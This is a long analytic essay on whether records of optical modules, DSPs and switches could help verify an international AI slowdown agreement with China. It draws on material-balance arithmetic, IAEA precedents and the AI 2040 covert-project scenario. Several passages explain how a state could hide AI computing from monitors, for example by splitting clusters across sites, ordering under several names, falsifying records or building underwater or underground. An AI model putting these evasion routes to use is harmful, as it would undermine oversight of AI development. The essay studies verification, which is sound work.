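Tenders could help answer this question, because China's large telecommunications carriers are state-owned and publish many of their purchases. An award normally identifies the switch supplier, and a monitor has to infer who made the chip. If Huawei wins, the chip may well be its own. If the order is for 51.2-terabit switches and the winner has no fast chip of its own, the chip is probably foreign.

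This inference can be wrong in both directions. Centec says that companies with their own chips, among which it counts Huawei, also buy chips from others. A switch maker could also combine several Chinese chips in one box. Six chips with 32 ports each can form a small two-tier network with 64 outside ports, so six of Centec's flagship chips could provide the same throughput as one 51.2-terabit chip. This switch would cost more and use more power, but a tender might list only the total throughput.

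Carriers also buy switches for much more than AI. Centec reports that the main Chinese carriers use switches with its chips on a large scale, as do banks, government bodies, transport companies and energy companies. Much of that equipment only needs ports of 100 gigabits or less, which Centec's smaller chips can support, so a carrier's use of domestic chips in its telephone network doesn't show that it could do without Broadcom in an AI cluster.

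Cloud companies buy the fastest switches, and less of their purchasing is public because most of them are private. According to the September 2025 report from 东吴证券, Broadcom has 90% of the market for switch chips in cloud data centers. That figure doesn't separate out Chinese buyers, and it may be out of date, because Nvidia has since become the largest seller of data-center Ethernet switches by revenue, according to IDC data that 陳 cites. But Centec, which knows the market well as the leading Chinese seller, describes the overall level of domestic supply in China as low.

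Tom's Hardware reports that China certifies domestic accelerators for state procurement. A similar requirement for switch chips would push carriers towards Huawei and Centec, and a tender that reserved part of an order for Chinese chips would be a sign of how far the change had gone. Installed equipment would change slowly. Centec says Ethernet switch chips stay in use for 8 to 10 years, so foreign switches that China bought in 2025 could still be running in an AI cluster in the 2030s without any new imports.

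## Verification studies: what weight supplier records can bear

Researchers who design AI agreements propose finding undeclared clusters mainly through chip tracking, inspections and informants. They treat supplier records as leads, since orders for parts can only suggest where to look. A verifier can see a Chinese company's domestic sales only if China agrees, so when China stops importing a part, another set of records comes under Chinese control.

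### Records as a supplement

Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would work against a state determined to cheat. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six that could each provide evidence of compliance independently of the others. Three rely on hardware: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hardware methods still need substantial research, while the others could start with little preparation.

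Baker and colleagues put information from data center suppliers on a separate list of 15 supplementary methods, along with satellite images and financial audits. They put a method there if it is too limited to do a whole job alone or if a cheating state could clearly get around it. Suppliers could provide the information in public statements or private disclosures. Data centers need many specialized components besides accelerators, so several kinds of supplier might notice a large project.

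Baker and colleagues also assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all conspire against the verifier under government direction. A Chinese module maker's order book could then be part of the deception.

An order book would take some work to forge because it has to agree with other records. Nuclear inspectors use a material balance, an account of what enters, leaves and stays in a plant, to find unexplained quantities. An inspector could try the same at a module factory. Suppose the factory makes only 1.6T modules with four CW lasers each. If it bought four million lasers but declared sales of 800,000 modules, which need 3.2 million, it would have to account for the other 800,000 lasers. Breakage and unsold stock might explain some of them. To hide the rest, the factory would need its laser supplier to falsify records too.

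Each additional person involved in a violation might also reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state would have to trust one of them and its employees. Baker and colleagues also count suppliers' staff among the people who could report a violation. A salesperson who knows where a large order of modules went could be more useful than the order book, which might identify the customer only by a code.

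### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a verifier could reliably find secret data centers. A state could, for example, divide a large training run on 100,000 accelerators among twenty sites of about 5,000 each. A site of that size with Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. They think a government could afford to split the run even if doing so made it 30% more expensive.

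Splitting the cluster would also make module orders less revealing. With 128-port switches, 5,000 accelerators fit in a two-tier network that needs four modules per accelerator, while a single network of 100,000 needs three tiers and six modules for each. Splitting the 100,000 across 20 sites would therefore take about 400,000 modules instead of 600,000, plus some equipment for the long-distance links between sites. The buyer could also place the orders under 20 different names.

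Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the accelerators from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Accelerators are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched for data centers would spend most of their time on irrelevant ones. Module orders have a similar weakness, because telephone companies and ordinary cloud services buy modules too.

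Chip tracking fails if a state can make accelerators in secret. A verifier would need Taiwan's cooperation to monitor production of TSMC's chips, and access to SMIC's plants in China to monitor production of Huawei's newer ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. The method would work equally well for a plant that used no foreign parts, but China would have to let the inspectors in.

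Some proposals would regulate clusters far too small to detect from supplier records. A draft treaty from November 2025 would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips, and short copper cables can connect them, so a violation might need no optical modules. Such a treaty has to rely on tracking the chips themselves.

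*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states that do not trust each other could still verify many kinds of agreement. But Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each worked on one of the studies above, also worked on this one, so the studies' shared conclusions are weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached them.

### How well chip tracking has worked so far

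US export controls have already tested chip tracking in practice, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000.

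An agreement might do better, because both governments would be trying to make it work and China could declare chips that smugglers had brought in earlier. But the estimate points to a general weakness of sales records, which identify the first buyer even though the goods may later change hands several times. Modules are smaller, cheaper and much more numerous than accelerators, so tracking them through resellers would be even harder.

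Trade statistics can sometimes reveal shipments missing from a seller's records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison was possible because two customs services recorded the same trade independently and China published its figures. A government hiding a cluster could stop publishing such figures, and purchases from Chinese factories would not appear in them anyway.

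Estimates of China's total AI computing are also rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent calculations that each gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten. The largest sources of uncertainty are smuggling and China's use of computers abroad. A monitor would want to compare the modules China buys with the accelerators it is known to have. If the number of accelerators might be wrong by a factor of several, a large surplus of modules could simply mean that China has more ordinary AI computing than the monitor thought.

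IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally and that the Commerce Department track US chip sales. Neither step needs Chinese consent. But if Chinese buyers moved to domestic chips, the sales records would cover a shrinking share of China's AI computing.

### AI 2040 and its covert-project model

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much computing a state could hide. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, a course the project recommends and names Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly.

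The two governments would first find the chips that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most are in data centers too large to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through customer records at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project expects to find 98.5% of chips this way. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites, where each could send auditors to check the other. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that a government could declare.

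These percentages could still allow a large covert project. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be three million, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. The plan also relies on accelerator sales records, which are mostly held outside China. When SMIC makes a Huawei chip and a Chinese cloud company buys it, the maker's and seller's records are both in China.

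In the project's model, a Chinese effort begins diverting chips a year before the deal. The model estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could take between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the effort later.

In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/400 of the world total. According to the scenario, this would make the project very slow, because computing power is a main driver of AI progress. Where China gets its parts affects the estimate of how much it could divert, but not this argument about speed. If SMIC could make many more accelerators than outsiders believed, diversion from known stocks would no longer be the main danger.

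Module records might help after chips have been diverted and are no longer tracked. At six modules per accelerator, 500,000 H100-class chips would need about three million modules. Newer chips, each with the computing power of several H100s, would need fewer modules for the same total computing power. Chinese factories could supply all the modules, so only China's own records or an informant would be likely to reveal the order.

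When AI Futures Project announced the plan, one critic argued in the discussion that limits on large clusters could fail because researchers would still be free to publish, and someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a milder version of this problem. They cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. A network of that size might need 4,000 modules, an order no supplier would find unusual.

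One reply to the critic was that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. A member of the project added that restrictions on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another commenter thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware less likely. If that is wrong, the critic's objection weakens the case for chip tracking as much as the case for supplier records.

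A different critic pointed out that somebody has to decide whether an unexplained quantity is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. This is a serious problem for module records, where unexplained quantities would be common. Inspectors who investigated every one would have little time for better leads, but ignoring them could let a cheating state hide its purchases among them.

### Limits on the network itself

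Supplier records could be more useful at declared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists networking as something an agreement might limit, so a known data center could break the rules by giving its accelerators faster connections than the agreement allows. Scher and Thiergart describe one such limit, under which groups of perhaps 128 accelerators would have fast internal connections and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough to receive questions and send text answers, but too slow for the exchanges that a large training run needs.

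Under this rule, a site should need few fast modules for its scale-out network. If a declared site had 10,000 accelerators and its supplier had delivered 60,000 800G modules, the operator would have to explain why. CloudMatrix would complicate this check because its scale-up links are also optical. But inspectors could still count the installed modules and trace the fibres, and this would work for both Chinese and foreign parts.

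Network hardware could also help a verifier check what a declared cluster is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that copy the traffic between accelerators and test whether it matches the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most closely guarded equipment in the cluster to capture all the traffic. If that equipment came from Huawei, the verifier would need Huawei's cooperation and a way to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

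### If China makes every part

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* names domestic chip manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring. Making modules and switches domestically would also evade it, but if a country stopped importing them, some kinds of evidence would be affected much more than others.

| Evidence | Whose cooperation the verifier needs | Effect if China makes every part |
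|---|---|---|
| Customs records of parts | Exporting countries | No new imports to count |
| Foreign sellers' order books | Foreign companies and governments | Only past sales remain |
| Chinese suppliers' records | China | Still useful, but open to falsification |
| Accelerators tracked from the factory | Governments that host the factories | Needs inspectors in Chinese factories |
| Inspections of declared sites | China | Little change |
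| Informants and other intelligence | None, though formal whistleblower programs need China's | More of the people who know are in China |

China could make every part and still import machines and materials for making them. Foreign records of those imports would give a rough upper limit on how much it could produce.

If China agreed to give inspectors access to its suppliers, they would get much better evidence than any of these foreign records provide. They could compare the accounts of laser, module and switch makers with one another and with deliveries to declared sites. But a government that allowed this would probably also allow inspections of its data centers and chip factories, which provide more direct evidence, and supplier records would then serve as a second check. Without access, supplier records are one of the few sources available, but they are also weakest as evidence.

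### North Korea's centrifuges

Nuclear monitors have already lost a set of import records in this way. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope used in bombs. Each machine separates only a little, so an enrichment plant uses many of them. Governments tried to detect secret plants by watching international trade in the specialized parts. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts a plant that, according to their guides, had 2,000 centrifuges.

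In September 2013 Joshua Pollack, a nonproliferation analyst, and Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that North Korea had learned to make important centrifuge parts itself. Their evidence came from public material, including North Korean scientific publications and state media. They concluded that other governments could no longer rely on tracking imports to detect the program's growth, because parts made inside North Korea don't cross a border. Export controls and sanctions on those parts would lose much of their effect for the same reason.

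The comparison with Chinese networking equipment holds well for imported parts. Once domestic production begins, a fall in imports could mean either that a program has slowed or that local factories have taken over. Public evidence also tends to be better for establishing that a country can make something than how much it makes for a secret customer. Pollack and Kemp could identify North Korea's new abilities from its publications, but they could not determine the number of centrifuges in plants that no outsider had seen.

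A plant with 2,000 centrifuges needs a few thousand of each main part, which a small factory can make. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's design needs 1.8 million optical modules, so the module makers have to run large production lines and buy millions of lasers. An order that large would involve many more people, any of whom might reveal it.

The larger volume does not make the order easy to spot, because Chinese factories already make far more modules than that for ordinary customers. North Korea had no comparable civilian centrifuge industry, so even a single shipment of centrifuge parts was suspicious.

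A centrifuge program can also rely on a modest number of machines that run for years, while a covert AI project would fall behind unless it kept buying new equipment, giving a monitor more than one chance to detect it. Its orders would also include accelerators, which China is much further from making without foreign help. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Memory imports could therefore remain a useful sign of a growing Chinese program even after China stopped importing laser and signal-processing chips.

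## A worked estimate: what counting imported parts would show about Chinese computing

An outsider who could count China's imports of DSPs could estimate, very roughly, how many accelerators the country connects in a year. The estimate would be too coarse to expose a hidden project of 100,000 accelerators. It would also depend on Chinese module makers continuing to buy their DSPs abroad. As they switch to Chinese chips, the calculation would give only a lower limit, and eventually no information.

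### The balance

DSPs are a good part to count because two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, sell most of them. If every module contains one DSP, the number of modules that stay in China in a year is:

modules kept = DSPs imported − DSPs re-exported inside modules − growth in stocks − losses

Customs codes group DSPs with other processors, so the quantities here are invented for illustration. Suppose China imports 50 million DSPs in a year and exports 42 million of them inside finished modules. If stocks stay level and nothing is lost, 8 million modules remain in China. At four modules per accelerator, they would connect 2 million accelerators.

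The scale is about right for 2026. If Chinese makers account for two-thirds of the shipments Cignal AI counts, they are making modules at a rate of about 53 million a year. Applied Optoelectronics' *From 800G to 1.6T* cites a forecast of nearly 63 million modules of 800G and above in 2026, and at the same two-thirds share, Chinese makers would supply a little over 40 million of them. The 84% export share is a guess. The two leading Chinese makers export more than 90% of their output by value, and smaller ones probably sell a larger share at home.

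### Subtracting two large numbers

The result is a small difference between two large flows, so modest errors in the flows matter a great deal. If the monitor knows each to within 2%, imports could be wrong by 1 million and re-exports by 0.84 million. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.00² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.3 million modules

That error is 16% of the 8 million modules, or about 325,000 accelerators at four modules each. If the monitor knew both flows to within 0.5%, the error would shrink to about 0.33 million modules, or 80,000 accelerators.

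The errors may not be independent. If the monitor overstated both flows by 2%, the mistakes would mostly cancel, leaving an error of 0.16 million. Overstating imports and understating re-exports by the same percentage would produce an error of 1.84 million.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains a formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once used to calculate the smallest loss of nuclear material its inspectors could expect to detect. That loss was 3.29 times the standard error of the measurement. The factor is twice 1.645 because an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors goes off only 5% of the time when no material is missing, and a loss has to exceed that level by another 1.645 standard errors to set it off 95% of the time.

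For a large Japanese reprocessing plant with a measurement error of 1%, the formula gave 246 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, so more than 30 bombs' worth could have gone missing without reliably triggering an alarm.

Suppose China declared 2 million new accelerators and the monitor used DSPs to look for undeclared ones. If the monitor knew the flows to within 2%, the formula would give a threshold of 4.3 million modules, so China would have to connect more than a million undeclared accelerators before the monitor could expect to notice. If it knew them to within 0.5%, the threshold would be about 270,000 accelerators.

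DSPs should be easier to account for than plutonium, because people can count them one at a time, while a reprocessing plant has to measure solutions and powders. Most of the error would come from resellers and missing records. An accuracy of 0.5% is therefore imaginable if the chip companies and the module makers, whose records are in China, both cooperate.

Chinese companies' factories in Thailand could make the balance more accurate, because the error depends on how many DSPs pass through China. If American suppliers shipped 30 million of the 50 million DSPs straight to Thailand, China would import 20 million and re-export 12 million. China would still keep 8 million, but a 2% error in each count would produce a smaller total error of 0.47 million modules, or about 117,000 accelerators. The monitor would then have to add any finished modules that China imported from Thailand.

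### Stocks, losses and other uses

Changes in stocks could easily be as large as the quantity being estimated. One week of imports in the illustration is almost a million DSPs, enough for 240,000 accelerators. Two months of extra stock at module makers would take 8.3 million DSPs, slightly more than the balance shows for all of China's new modules. A monitor who missed this would report 2 million accelerators when the makers had supplied modules for none. If the makers used up that stock the following year, that year's estimate would be too low.

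Factory losses also grow with total production, including production for export. If 3% of DSPs failed during assembly, the loss would be 1.5 million chips, which the monitor could mistake for evidence of 375,000 accelerators.

Lyman describes a similar problem at a Japanese plutonium fuel plant, where powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. By 1994 the operator could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. It spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. Counting scrapped chips is much cheaper, but an inspector needs access to the factory to do it.

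Some modules stay in China without adding AI computing. Data centers replace modules that fail, and telephone companies and ordinary cloud services buy the same classes of equipment. If a quarter of the 8 million modules went to these uses, the number of new accelerators would be 1.5 million instead of 2 million. A monitor could subtract an allowance for these uses, but a government hiding a cluster could describe its modules as telephone equipment.

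### From modules to computing power

The number of modules per accelerator is harder to know than the number of DSPs. Eight million modules would connect 4 million accelerators at two modules each, or 1.3 million at six each.

Even one company's designs vary. Patel and Nishball explain that Nvidia's clusters have a front-end network, separate from the main scale-out network, with one port for every two or four GPUs. If both networks have two tiers and use optics throughout, the front-end network raises the total from four modules per GPU to five or six. Google's newest accelerators use another layout, which TrendForce describes as having direct links between neighbouring chips and optical switches that route the light itself.

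Modules without DSPs are a more serious problem, because linear-drive systems such as Huawei's CloudMatrix use them and so add nothing to the balance. According to SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, co-packaged optics also make the DSP unnecessary.

A count of accelerators would still not show their total computing power, which depends on the type of chip. ChinaTalk counts Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet US export limits, as about 0.15 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77. Two million accelerators would therefore be equal to about 300,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or about 1.5 million if they were all 910Cs.

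The balance also leaves out computing that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk's median estimate for this is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of its total for China.

### As Chinese DSPs replace imports

Suppose China still connects 2 million accelerators with 8 million modules, but Chinese designers start to supply some of the DSPs. Imports fall while re-exports stay at 42 million. The table gives what the monitor would calculate and the lower limit it could state with 95% confidence.

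| Share of DSPs for Chinese use made in China | DSPs imported (million) | Modules found by the balance (million) | Accelerators implied (million) | Lower limit, flows known to 2% (million) | Lower limit, flows known to 0.5% (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| A quarter | 48 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Half | 46 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| All | 42 | 0 | 0 | None | None |

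Better records narrow the error but cannot account for DSPs made in China. If China makes half of the DSPs it uses, even a monitor with very accurate records can say only that China connected at least 870,000 accelerators, less than half the true number. If China makes all of them, the balance is zero whether it has built no accelerators or 2 million. These limits assume that the monitor has corrected for stocks and other uses.

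Even a drop in imports from 8 million to 6 million could reflect new Chinese DSPs, slower construction, or a switch to modules without DSPs, and import records alone would not show which.

The estimate would fail sooner if exported modules also contained Chinese DSPs. Suppose Chinese DSPs supplied half of domestic use and also went into 4 million exported modules. China would import 42 million DSPs and export 42 million modules, so the balance would be zero even though 4 million foreign DSPs had stayed in China. This error is easier to correct, because foreign customers can open a sample of the modules they buy and estimate how many contain Chinese DSPs.

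### Huawei's memory and processor stocks

Estimates of Huawei's accelerator production already have this problem. AI accelerators usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, so the number of finished products can be uncertain by a factor of two even when the stock of parts is known.

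Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. Half will use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, and another 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. About 430,000 will rely on the old stockpile and on HBM smuggled in 2025, and the remaining 80,000 will use other smuggled HBM. A complete count of foreign memory would cover about a third of the units, but a count of legal imports during 2026 would cover none.

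Huawei also had a stock of processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into its accelerators. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of them. ChinaTalk puts Huawei's total output at about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, which have one die, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Those chips account for 1.9 million dies, and the other million would be enough for 500,000 more 910Cs.

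The gap does not prove that Huawei has hidden accelerators, because the two estimates cover different periods and some dies may have failed in packaging or stayed in storage. But dies from SMIC would make the gap larger. An inspector would have to see Huawei's stocks and scrap records to explain it.

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output are closer together. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 units, while TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a lower figure from Mizuho Securities. This similarity is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because analysts who use the same leaks and supplier gossip can agree and still be wrong.

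### What a monitor could still observe

If China stopped importing DSPs, a monitor would have to estimate what Chinese factories can make and look for the clusters directly. The monitor could make many of these observations without China's consent, but most of those would cover only large sites or maximum production.

| What to watch | Is China's consent needed? | For a national total | For finding one site |
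|---|---|---|---|
| Laser and chip factories | No for satellite images, yes for entry | Upper limit on output | No direct use |
| Production equipment and materials bought abroad | No, if exporting countries share records | Upper limit on output | No direct use |
| Tenders | No, while China publishes them | Partial count | Sometimes name the buyer or place |
| Staff | No for informants, yes for interviews and formal whistleblower programs | Little use | Potentially very useful |
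| Electricity | Yes for utility records, no for images of power lines | Rough check | Useful for large sites |
| Buildings | No for satellites, yes for overflights and inspections | Partial count | Useful above about 10 megawatts |

#### Factories, equipment and materials

Epoch AI already uses factory capacity to estimate China's HBM production. It starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that the memory maker CXMT will expand from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It then assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the 2026 output and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Each step adds uncertainty, and only the companies' own records could confirm Huawei's share.

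Counting lasers could give a similar upper limit. Cignal AI reports that nearly all 1.6T modules now use silicon photonics, so a typical one needs four CW lasers. Yuanjie had the capacity to make about 30 million data-center lasers in 2025, enough for 7.5 million of these modules or 15 million 400G modules. A monitor would have to add other makers' capacity and imported lasers, subtract exports, and guess how much of the capacity the factories had used.

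Foreign suppliers' records of machines and materials would help to check such an estimate, at least until China replaced the foreign machines too.

#### Tenders and staff

Tenders can connect equipment to a buyer, which a production estimate cannot do, but public information of this kind is incomplete. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) collected public information on 775 data-center projects outside the United States and found gaps, especially for China. Some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects. A secret military project is the least likely to publish a tender, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that no project exists.

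Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Regular private meetings between inspectors and employees would make a whistleblower program more effective, but China would have to allow them. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs.

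#### Power and buildings

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data center can be before outsiders stop noticing it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that resembles a hotel's or hospital's. A 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

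Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to hide those sites. They conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents remain possible.

Electricity records might reveal a data center in an ordinary-looking building, because data centers draw a large, steady load. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so inspectors would have to check many false leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that states could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive. China would still have to provide the utility records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

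### A national total and a single site

A national balance can miss a project large enough to matter. Spreading 100,000 accelerators over twenty sites would take 400,000 modules. That is only about 1.2 times the error in the illustration when the monitor knows both flows to within 0.5%. To meet the old IAEA standard, the monitor would have to know both flows to better than 0.2%.

Several years of data could help if the errors were random. If a government took another 400,000 modules every year, the hidden total would grow in proportion to the number of years, while the random error would grow only with the square root of that number. The monitor would still need eight annual balances at 0.5% accuracy to reach the IAEA standard. More years of data would not help if the records were wrong in the same way each year.

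Accelerator records have a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is a hundred times the size of a site that satellites can usually find.

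Finding a site requires evidence tied to a place, and a scarce part can sometimes provide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hidden underwater facilities with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that heat would rarely reveal them, except in very shallow or calm water. The best opportunity to detect them is during construction, when a monitor could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and use tracking signals to follow the ships that lay power cables. Ordinary optical modules come from factories that ship millions of them to thousands of places, so an order for modules does not help locate a site in this way. The same study considers underground data centers easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a builder could disguise their construction as mining.

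## What Chinese suppliers can see of Western clusters

Chinese module makers know how many modules their American customers want, how fast the modules must be and when they must arrive. They sometimes learn about a new kind of network years before anyone installs it, because they help customers develop and test the optics. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government uses this information, although Chinese law allows the government to ask for it. For large commercial clusters, the order books would mostly add detail to what American companies already publish. They would reveal much less about a classified American cluster that used American modules.

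### What suppliers learn from their customers

Innolight and Eoptolink together supply about half of the transceiver market outside China, by value. DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 57.3% of Innolight's revenue in 2025 and 61.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 share comes to about 21.9 billion yuan ($3.1 billion). The Next Web's *The AI boom's least glamorous winner just filed for a $5bn listing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among Eoptolink's customers.

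A much smaller company, founded in Wuhan in 2011, has described its dealings with customers in more detail. It earned 68% of its 2025 revenue in North America. The table separates what the company says it receives from what it could infer.

| Source of information | What the Wuhan company receives | What it could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Quantity, specification, price | Size of the customer's building program |
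| Price negotiations | Expected future purchases of major customers | Growth before the customer places the orders |
| Delivery instructions | Dates and destinations | Where and when a cluster will open |
| Qualification tests | Results from the customer's real or simulated network | Design of a future cluster |
| Warranty returns | Faulty modules | Number of modules in service |

A large customer usually splits its orders among several makers, so each maker has to estimate the total. Suppose a cloud company orders a million modules from Innolight for the coming year, and Innolight believes it has between 40% and 60% of that customer's business. Innolight can then estimate that the customer is buying 1.7 to 2.5 million modules, enough for roughly 280,000 to 420,000 accelerators at six modules each. Someone who could also read Eoptolink's order book would get a narrower range. The two competitors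 have no reason to share their order books, but the Chinese government could ask for both.

Delivery dates are a good guide to when a cluster will start running. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* quotes John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, warning that AI chips could sit unused until the transceivers arrive. Delivery addresses are a less reliable guide to where the cluster is, because a customer can have modules sent to a warehouse or to a factory that assembles its servers.

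The most sensitive information may come from development work. The Wuhan company says it helps plan its main customers' products and set their specifications. Its laboratory in Silicon Valley tests products for American customers and passes the results to its engineers in China. It is also developing optics with some customers for the switches and servers of scale-up networks. Its engineers would probably need to know how many optical links each switch or server will have, which suggests how many accelerators the customer wants to connect.

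Suppliers can learn about clusters well before they are built. Tom's Hardware reports that production of 3.2T modules is not expected to expand until 2028, with installation from 2029. A Chinese maker that discusses these modules with American customers in 2026 may be learning about networks three years before they exist, though the customers may change their plans in that time.

A maker can use returns to roughly check how many modules a customer has in use. If 0.5% of a customer's modules fail each year and the customer returns 2,500 a year, it has about 500,000 in service. The 0.5% rate is a guess, but a maker would know its own products' failure rates fairly well.

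### Whether Beijing uses the information

There is no published case of the Chinese government using a module maker's customer data to estimate American computing capacity. US officials have publicly raised concerns about tampering with the modules, but have said little or nothing about the suppliers' order books.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no supplier has shared order data with the Chinese government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and a company that received a request could hardly tell its American customers. The most likely use of the data would also be hard to detect, because an analyst in Beijing could combine the orders with public figures in an estimate that never left the government.

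Innolight's corporate structure gives its customers' information only limited protection. The Wire China reports that a separate company in the group, TeraHop, handles research and sales for overseas markets. Customers' technical plans might therefore stay with a fairly small group of people outside China. But the factories in Suzhou and elsewhere need forecasts to plan production, so managers in China must know at least the quantities and speed classes.

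Innolight would also risk more than half of its revenue if American cloud companies discovered that it had passed on their plans. That is a good reason to doubt that the company would volunteer the data, but little protection against a legal demand.

### Spying through the module

Washington is debating a different danger, that somebody could tamper with the module itself. According to Tom's Hardware, officials worry that Beijing could use compromised transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centers remotely. ChinaTalk argues that only disruption is plausible.

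A module would have to read data to steal it. ChinaTalk says that hyperscalers encrypt their traffic before it reaches the module, and quotes Microsoft's statement that traffic within and between regions of Azure, its cloud service, is encrypted by default. That statement doesn't show whether every link between accelerators in a training cluster is encrypted, and encryption could add delay on those links, where delay is most harmful.

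Even if the traffic were unencrypted, the module would have to store the data and send it out. A module has a small processor and a little memory, and Cignal AI points out that it has no "external management connection". A 1.6T module carries 200 gigabytes per second. If it had one megabyte of spare memory, which is a guess, the traffic would fill that memory in five millionths of a second. Anything the module sent to China over the network would have to get through the customer's own switches and security systems.

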